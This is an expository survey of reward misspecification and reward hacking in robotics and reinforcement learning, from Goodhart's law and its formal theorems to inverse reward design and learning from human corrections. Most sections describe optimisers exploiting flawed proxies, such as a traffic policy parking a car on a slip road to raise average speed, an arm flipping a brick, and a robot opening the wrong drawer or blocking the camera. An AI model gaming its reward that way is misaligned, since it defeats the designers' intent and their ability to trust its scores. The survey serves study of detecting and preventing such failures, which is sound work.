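A flawed criterion may do no harm while the optimiser is weak. Suppose a factory gains when its cart drives faster, but speed also wears out the wheels, so the true value of running the cart at speed $v$ is $v - v^2/4$ in suitable units. The engineer forgets about wear and has the controller maximise speed.

| Speed (the proxy) | Wear | True value |
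|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | −3 |

Up to a speed of 2, improving the proxy also increases the true value, so an engineer who tests only slow carts has no reason to doubt the proxy. Above 2, the true value falls while the proxy keeps improving, and above 4, running the cart is worse for the factory than leaving it parked. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

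"Worse" is ambiguous here, since a cart at speed 3 does worse than one at speed 2 but is still worth running. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restates a definition of reward hacking by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that counts only the more serious failure. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and the policy that maximises the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy usually drives the cart at a speed of about 1, maximising speed counts as reward hacking only if the cart can go faster than about 3.

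### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such a decline is unavoidable. In their model, several attributes $s_i$ describe the world, and people's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits what is possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so once the limit is reached, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

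If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

How much harm this does depends on how worn the cart's wheels are allowed to get. The cart has two attributes, its speed $v$ and the condition of its wheels, which can be no better than $-v^2/4$. If a cut-out keeps wheel condition from falling below −1, the controller settles at a speed of 2, which happens to be ideal. With a minimum of −4 the true value ends at 0, and with a minimum of −9 it ends at −3.

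The main theorem says when an incomplete proxy always leads to ruin, meaning that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, provided a missing attribute can fall far enough. This happens exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up:

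$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

For the cart, the sensitivity of speed is $2/v$ and that of wheel condition is 1. These are equal at $v = 2$, where the true value peaks. Beyond that speed, going faster harms the wheels more than it benefits the factory.

One remedy is to make the robot hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard for attributes nobody has listed. It would also prevent the cart from speeding up at all, because extra speed always causes wear.

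Another remedy is to let a person revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot might destroy much of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot doesn't waste resources like that, and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, the person can guarantee an improvement by always listing the most sensitive attributes. For the cart, that means rewarding speed up to 2 and then stopping. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex. At each revision, the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. The person never has to write down the whole utility function but must know which attributes matter most at the moment.

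### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies a much stricter standard. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change from one policy to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

One example is a household robot that can clean any of three rooms, which its owner values equally. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. Rounding can cause the same problem. A proxy can safely count rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2 as 1 each. But if the third room is worth 3, cleaning the first two, worth 2.5 together, scores higher than cleaning the third.

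Even the attic-and-bedroom reward fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 60%, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.6 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0. The first robot scores higher but is worth less to the owner, 0.6 compared with 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose from all policies, including random ones, raising the expected proxy reward can lower the expected true reward unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state. If two such sums vary across policies and rank them differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the robot to policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

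The theorem's main condition is that policies can vary continuously. With a finite list of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. The attic-and-bedroom reward is an example if the robot never acts at random. A planner that chooses among a few surveyed routes also has a finite list, and its engineer can check the ranking directly.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee based on the proxy alone, so any guarantee has to come from limiting the policies or the optimisation.

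### When to stop optimising

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for limiting how far a proxy is optimised. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the machine takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in that space. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then moves along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, the first stretch improves both, but the true reward may fall after the optimiser turns.

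Suppose the designer is sure that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. If a side turns the search by an angle $\varphi$, the proxy rises only $\cos\varphi$ times as fast as it would with no side in the way. The true reward could fall once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, so the designer should stop when $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\theta$. With $\theta = 30°$, the designer should stop when a change in behaviour raises the proxy less than half as much as an unobstructed change of the same size would.

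The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls, but only if $\theta$ is an upper bound. If the designer is too optimistic about the proxy, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small artificial problems with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and never fell with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem. The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the given angle of the proxy could fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. Less was lost when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for tasks where avoiding a decline is essential.

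### Does a perfect optimiser cause a catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain for a very capable system to optimise it safely, when the reward scores only outcomes. The paper sets its benchmark for safety between two values. One is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. Such a policy is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the value of skilfully optimising a reward unrelated to what people want, which is probably much worse, according to the paper.

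The paper proves that the number of bits the reward must contain is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest value that counts as safe, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value of optimising an unrelated reward. $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart these two values are when both are treated as probabilities. $p$ is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $d_{\text{KL}}$ is about 4 bits. The reward must then contain at least half a terabyte of information about people's preferences if $p$ is one in a trillion, or at least 40 bits if $p$ is one in ten.

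The theorem assumes that how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other. This assumption is a poor fit for most machines, since a gripper 1 mm from its target is nearly as good as one 2 mm away. A second theorem allows for clusters of equally good outcomes, and $p$ then becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. The paper argues that this needn't help much, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones may be too. But a competent arm can almost always get its gripper within 5 mm of a target, so $p$ is close to 1 and the bound is tiny.

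Other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to controllers. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance, but most designers revise it after watching the machine, which should work better according to the paper. It also assumes that the environment is known and that the system finds the exact optimum. It doesn't cover rewards that penalise commands directly, as most control costs do. The argument is therefore more relevant to a powerful system acting in the world at large than to a robot arm.

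The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy to some limited extent does better than the harmless baseline, provided some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't identify the proxy or the right amount of optimisation.

### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

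Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main early experiment on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Some rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in too narrow an area.

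| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Quantity | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Area | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalty on ill health too small | Weight | No |
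| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game | Penalty on jerky movement too small | Weight | No |
| Video game | Survival without shooting instead of points | Quantity | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Quantity | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic task, a policy controlled a few of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. Small networks learned to merge while disturbing the traffic only slightly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 slow to 25 m/s. If it stays on the slip road, the others travel at 30 m/s and the average over all 21 is 28.6 m/s. Stopping the car therefore gives a higher average speed, even though its passenger never reaches their destination.

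The glucose controller gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its reward was based on the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true objective was the patient's expected cost. An emergency hospital visit cost \$1,350 and a unit of insulin cost \$0.32, so avoiding one visit saved the price of about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost went up. A patient who can afford the insulin might well prefer the larger networks' treatment, so this case counts as a failure only if cost is the true objective.

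Pan and colleagues also varied capabilities other than network size. They let the traffic policy set its acceleration more finely, gave the epidemic policy more test results and trained the video-game policy for longer. In each case the true reward tended to fall. The reward used for the longer training penalised jerky movement too little, a flaw that had seemed harmless when only the network size changed.

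The sudden falls are more worrying because performance at smaller sizes gave little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted small network. The best method varied by task, and every method they reported did little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one task.

### Falling over instead of walking

In the early 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on how fast they moved over the ground. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over. When a uniform pole 10 m high topples, its centre of mass moves 5 m sideways, further than a bad walker gets in a short trial. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse before the timing began.

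*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes about such surprises, which its organisers requested through mailing lists. Collections like this show that optimisers exploit loopholes, but not how often, because people rarely submit examples of rewards that worked as intended.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) report similar failures in training a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their reward per step was 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for holding it above the table and 1 for having it stacked. While they were designing the reward, one arm learned to flip the brick over because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Another picked the brick up but never stacked it, and a third learned a grip that made stacking impossible.

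The arm that flipped the brick and the arm that held it instead of stacking it need different remedies. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the first arm collected reward its designers never meant to give, so a better optimiser would only make it flip the brick more reliably. The second arm was missing out on reward, so better optimisation would improve its result. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 points, while stacking it within ten steps earns about 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only when the arm succeeds more than about 28% of the time. An arm that is still learning and succeeds less often than that earns more by holding on, and may then never get the practice it needs.

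Popov and colleagues solved the task with a fuller set of intermediate rewards. They also found that the arm could learn from the plain reward for stacked bricks if training episodes began at random points along successful attempts by an earlier controller. Removing the intermediate rewards leaves fewer loopholes, but this approach requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

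Designers increasingly compute the reward with a neural network that scores the robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. Skalse and colleagues mention an early failure in which a robot got an undeserved high score by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a failure that is harder to notice. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They took a policy that sometimes succeeded and trained it further in simulation on scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. They compared this with training on the simulator's own record of task completion, and ran the resulting policies on a real arm.

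| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with edited images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, training on Robometer produced eight more successes in 120 trials but also 19 more openings of the wrong drawer. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement, but the robot was worse overall if one wrong opening does more than about 42% as much harm as one success does good. The real-arm figures are imprecise with so few trials, but the simulated runs and training on a second reward model showed the same pattern.

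Robometer also did well on the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because the arm had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To explain why both outcomes became more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that penalises departures from the initial policy. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of a whole trial $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its score, the best policy has

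$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. When optimisation is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all trials. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong drawers 0.61, while the average over all trials was only 0.32. As a rough check, giving every trial the average score for its type and setting $\beta$ to 0.5 predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to the measured 27% and 25%.

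Under harder optimisation, the highest scores matter most. In another experiment, a simpler policy chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined the arm's motion. One optimiser concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, the arm came to go mostly for the wrong drawers, and success fell in both runs.

Designers can use this explanation to test for the problem before training. They run the initial policy a few hundred times, label the failures, and check whether wrong-object trials score higher on average than the trials they could replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues had made the prediction beforehand in seven of them. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the policy to stack the wrong block more often after training. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to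 zero in the other two.

The researchers address this by editing the images before Robometer scores them. After each simulated trial, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and renders the images again, so the robot earns nothing for moving the wrong drawer. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method requires a simulator for training but no human labels. A more obvious fix, giving no reward whenever another object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful trials often nudged the other drawers too.

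### Why many proxies do no harm

Optimising a wrong reward harder often does no damage. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards caused no decline in the true reward as networks grew, and the true reward never fell in about 80% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Neither figure estimates how often engineers' own proxies fail, because Pan and colleagues built the flaws deliberately and Karwowski and colleagues generated their rewards at random.

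The most important factor seems to be whether improving the proxy comes at the expense of something it leaves out. In the video game, one proxy rewarded surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, while the true objective was points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which are worth points, so the true score rose too. On the motorway, by contrast, the policy could raise average speed by making someone wait.

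The kind of flaw in the proxy may matter too. Among Pan and colleagues' rewards, wrong weights made the real result worse in one case out of four, while measuring the wrong quantity or too narrow an area did so in four out of five. A badly weighted term still penalises the behaviour to some extent, unlike a missing one. Nine cases are too few to settle this, especially as one of the apparently harmless weights caused a decline with longer training.

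Physical limits also stop many controllers from pushing a proxy far enough to do harm. A cart that can't exceed a speed of 2 can safely maximise speed, but the same software may ruin the wheels once the factory fits a stronger motor. Some proxies penalise the failure they would otherwise most encourage. Song and colleagues' gate-progress reward, for example, penalised collisions.

Learned rewards can be useful despite their flaws. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that none of the vision-language models it tested scored every kind of robot task well. But real robots trained with the paper's own reward model did better than those trained with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and came closer to the results achieved with human-provided rewards.

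Pan and colleagues found no hacking where the proxy and the true reward were highly correlated, but most of the proxies that did cause hacking were still positively correlated with the true reward, so only a strong correlation is reassuring. Luo and colleagues' test is more specific because it examines failures that training is likely to make more common. But it can only score failures that the initial policy already makes, and a larger network may learn a new one, such as parking on the slip road.

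## Can the real goal be inferred from the proxy or from behaviour?

A designer can't test for a failure that nobody has thought of. One response is for the robot to treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a complete definition. Theorems about over-optimised proxies rule out a guarantee based on the proxy alone, so the robot needs further information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the situations the designer had in mind as that information.

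### Reading a reward in context

They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in those situations but may be wrong in others. Here the designer has limits, whereas in Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem the learner had limits and the designer knew the true objective.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights on those features. If the true weights are $w^*$, the probability that the designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ is

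$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big),$$

where the average covers the trajectories that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. A larger $\beta$ represents a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible $w^*$ once the robot has seen $\tilde w$.

Suppose a designer writes a reward of −1 for each cell of dirt and −2 for each cell of grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer never thinks about it and lava scores 0. On that map, a robot maximizing this reward crosses 8 cells of dirt. The designer considered only one other reward, which swaps the scores for dirt and grass. With that reward, the robot would cross 6 cells of grass.

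Suppose two candidates for the true reward both match the written one on dirt and grass, but one gives lava 0 and the other gives it −100. Under either candidate, the dirt route on the training map scores −8 and the grass route −12. With $\beta = 1$, a designer with either goal would write the first reward with probability $e^{-8}/(e^{-8}+e^{-12})$, or about 98%. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and if the candidates were equally likely beforehand, they still are. A designer who preferred grass, with the scores for dirt and grass swapped, would write the first reward only about once in 22,000 times, so the written reward is strong evidence that the designer prefers dirt to grass.

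On a new map, the short route crosses 4 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, and the long route crosses 9 cells of dirt.

| Route | Value if lava scores 0 | Value if lava scores −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −4 | −104 |
| Long | −9 | −9 |

A robot that optimizes the written reward as given drives through the lava, while one that plans for the worse of the two candidate rewards takes the long route and gives up at most 5 points.

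Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grid maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In the simplest test, the sensors could identify lava, but the written reward gave it an arbitrary score. Their method reliably kept the robot out of lava. In another test, two sensors indicated the same terrain for every cell in training, but on the new map one indicated the target and the other grass where there was lava. The method sent the robot to the target that both sensors identified.

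They then removed the lava detector and described each cell by 50 raw numbers. When the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, the results resembled those of the simpler tests. When the designer first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets, the robot entered lava more often under every method, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target.

### Acting on several possible rewards

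Averaging over the candidates would discard much of this information, because a robot that maximises the average reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. If an unfamiliar cell is equally likely to be worth −100 or +100, the short route across it is worth −4 on average, and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward.

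The worst case depends on what counts as zero, which is usually arbitrary. Suppose one action scores 5 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, while another scores 3 under both. The second action has the better worst case. If we subtract the first action's score under each candidate, the first action scores 0 and 0 and the second scores −2 and +2. The ranking of the actions under each candidate is unchanged, but the first action now has the better worst case. Of the reference points the researchers compared, typical behaviour in training worked best on their maps, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

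Caution can also make the robot miss rewards. If the unfamiliar cell turns out to hold a pot of gold worth 100 points, the short route scores 96, and the cautious robot gives up 105 points by going round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that robots will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Recent methods try to limit this pessimism. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers only rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Over a wide range of correlations, its policies got higher average reward, with less variation, than those from ORPO, an earlier method that keeps a policy close to a trusted one. The designer still has to judge how good the proxy is, much as with Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

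Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the score of an action in proportion to the doubt about it:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the action's estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five learned estimates of it, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among people who score the action. With the weights set to $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, an action with $\mu = 4$, $\sigma_m = 0.4$ and $\sigma_h = 2$ scores only 0.57, so the robot prefers an action with $\mu = 1$ and no disagreement of either kind.

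Singha tested this in simulated grids containing traps that paid a reward but harmed the true objective. On the largest grid, visits to traps fell by about 93% compared with ordinary learning. On the smallest, the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, which was still a loss, and the learner headed for the real goal only after about 400 of 500 training episodes. The apparent return fell from 57.8 to 9.1, so the gap between apparent and true return narrowed from 77.6 to 13.1. (The paper gives 3.2 for the second gap, which doesn't match its own definition.)

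The test favoured the method. Its three annotators were programs, and Singha wrote one to give the traps moderately high scores and another to score them erratically, so their scores were bound to differ on the states the robot should avoid. Real scorers may make the same mistake as each other. Luo and colleagues' reward model scored wrong drawers nearly as highly as right ones, and if several scorers did that, their scores would differ little and the discount would have little effect.

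The formula also gives bad results when values are negative, because doubt about a bad action then raises its score. For example, an action worth −10 with a denominator of 5 scores −2, so the robot would choose it over an undisputed action worth −3.

### Inferring a cost from movement

Behaviour can be evidence of a goal even when nobody has written a reward. Engineers who infer a cost from observed motion call this inverse optimal control, and RL researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Kalman posed the problem for linear control laws in 1964. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce their problem to this one in one of their approximations, which treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as expert demonstrations.

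The main difficulty is that different cost functions can produce the same motion. Suppose we watch the factory's cart go round the 2 m hump every day. It may be minimising energy, or it may be avoiding slopes to keep its load level. Watching it take the same route for more days won't show us which. Testing it on a 1.2 m hump would, because crossing that hump takes less energy than going round, so only a cart that avoids slopes would still make the detour.

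Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for composite cost functions in arm movement planning*, designed a human reaching experiment with this problem in mind. When people move a hand between two points on a horizontal plane, several proposed costs predict much the same nearly straight path, with a smooth rise and fall in speed. The researchers instead asked 20 people to close their eyes and touch a vertical bar 2.5 m tall at any height they liked. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 movements.

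People could have touched the bar almost anywhere within reach, but most were consistent. From a given posture, the height they chose had a standard deviation of only about 4.5 cm. The candidate cost functions predicted very different heights and paths, so the chosen height helped to distinguish between them.

There were eight candidates: jerkiness of the hand, acceleration of the joints, jerkiness of the joints, squared torque, rate of change of torque, mechanical work, neural effort, and the length of the path on a scale based on kinetic energy. Berret and colleagues looked for the mixture that best reproduced each person's average movements. If $C_i$ is the $i$th cost and $\alpha_i$ its weight, the search has two levels:

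$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \text{error}\big(q_\alpha,\, q_{\text{measured}}\big), \qquad q_\alpha = \arg\min_q \sum_{i=1}^{8} \alpha_i C_i(q).$$

The inner level computes the best movement $q_\alpha$ for a given set of weights. The outer level compares it with the recorded movement, using both the greatest distance between the two paths and the greatest difference in how they bend, and then adjusts the weights.

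For 15 of the 20 people, the result was mainly a mix of mechanical work and joint smoothness. Across all 20, work made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Berret and colleagues then fixed one mix of work and joint acceleration for all people and postures, and compared its predictions with those of each cost alone.

| Cost | Average error in where the finger touched the bar | Shape of the path |
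|---|---|---|
| Joint smoothness | about 5 cm | Bends the wrong way from two postures |
| Mechanical work | about 11 cm | Bends too much from the same two postures |
| Fixed mix | about 8 cm | Close match from all five |

The mix of criteria gave the most realistic paths overall, but joint smoothness alone better predicted where people touched the bar. Minimising squared torque, which robot designers favour, gave the least realistic paths because it relied heavily on gravity to carry the arm to the bar.

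This fit doesn't establish that the brain computes work and smoothness. The search covered only weighted sums of eight costs, all taken from earlier theories, and an untested cost might have fit better. The search could also have stopped at a local optimum, although restarts from different weights gave similar answers. Berret and colleagues concede that a theory allowing any combination of costs for any task could explain almost every result and might be impossible to refute. Even a correct cost for a human arm would partly reflect tired muscles and vulnerable joints, which a robot doesn't have.

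### Indifference or neglect?

When people demonstrate a task for a robot, their movements also reflect what they were paying attention to. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not matter to them, or they may have been too focused on the cup to think about it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studies one way to address such problems, which is to observe when people intervene. A robot can also ask them.

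Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, take the second approach. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they gave it. Only the product matters, so the demonstrations look the same whether $\theta_i$ or $\beta_i$ is zero. No amount of data of the same kind can separate the two.

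Their program looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It uses a language model to discard features that few people would care about, then names the remaining uncertain ones and asks for new demonstrations that take account of them. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

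Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The researchers compared three requests for new demonstrations. One named the neglected feature, one gave no extra information, and one came after the robot had shown what it would do. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the behaviour produced by the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the whole range from worst to best. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021. The request with no extra information lowered it by 0.018, and the request made after showing the robot's behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

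The gain was small and came mostly from how the program used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, the score fell by 0.017 even with the feature named. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But that weighting is justified only if the program has information about what people were attending to, which it gets by asking about a named feature. The experimenters also ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so only the simulations tested whether the program could identify it.

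### Pushing the robot's arm

Corrections take less effort than full demonstrations, because people intervene only when something is wrong. Suppose a robot carries a cup too high above a table and someone pushes the arm down. A standard method compares the features of the planned path, $\Phi_R$, with those of the path after the push, $\Phi_D$, and changes the weights in its cost:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R).$$

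If the only feature is total height along the path and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, a push that lowers the total from 10 to 8 raises the penalty on height by 0.2. The robot then replans and stays lower for the rest of the task.

The moment at which someone intervenes is evidence too. Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who were supervising a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. The method turns each correction into comparisons and fits a value function $V$ to them. If a person prefers behaviour $a$ to behaviour $b$, the model gives that preference the probability

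$$P(a \succ b) = F\!\left(\frac{V(a) - V(b)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of one $\sigma$ in value corresponds to a probability of about 84%. Some comparisons state that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced. Others assume that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until the person stepped in.

The comparisons from after the intervention were better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the later ones. Combining the two did well at both tasks, and worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data. However, the training used the true goals as labels, which a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have. Wang and Fitzgerald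 also did not use the learned values to control a robot.

Even good evidence about the goal is of limited use if the robot can't represent the cost behind it. With the same comparisons, the error in inferring the goal was 1.57 when the value function was a weighted sum of the features and 0.07 when it was a small neural network, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

### Goals the robot cannot represent

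Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm so that it holds a cup upright, but the robot's cost function includes only height above the table. The push also happens to lower the arm slightly. Under the standard rule, the robot infers that the person wants the cup lower, and the person has to correct that too. Considering several candidate cost functions doesn't help if all of them are wrong.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such cases by asking how efficient the push was. If $u$ is the actual push and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, the robot's confidence that it understands the correction is

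$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Treat the push as a simple force and suppose that only its downward part affects height. Someone who pushes 10 N down and 2 N sideways has a squared force of 104, against a minimum of 100, so the difference is 4. Someone who pushes 2 N down and 10 N sideways could have achieved the same change in height with a squared force of 4, so the difference is 100. The robot's confidence is 25 times lower for the second push. It multiplies the change in weights by the probability that its features explain the push, so the second push hardly changes them.

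In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this method brought the robot's final behaviour significantly closer to what people had been asked to teach when the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. It made no significant difference when the robot had that feature. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, though they didn't feel that the robot understood or completed the task any better. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a correction prevents new mistakes but still leaves the cup tilted. The robot can stop and ask for help, but someone then has to supply the missing feature.

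Detection can also fail. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their own bodies, but gave the robot a cost function that covered only efficiency, the table and a laptop. From one starting position, no combination of these explained the movements, and the robot's confidence was appropriately low. From a different starting position, some people's movements also kept the cup well clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that these people wanted to protect the laptop. It needed movements from other participants, who had ignored the laptop, before its confidence fell.

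The robot made the opposite error with a goal it did know about. The cost for staying near the table added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best movement was straight down and then across. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural, and a single demonstration looked too much like noise for the robot to identify the goal clearly. With all 12 demonstrations, it identified the right goal.

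Giving the robot a larger set of possible cost functions would cover more goals but make a missing goal harder to detect, because some function in the set would be more likely to explain any one push. The robot would then need many corrections, in varied situations, before it became clear that no single function explained them all.
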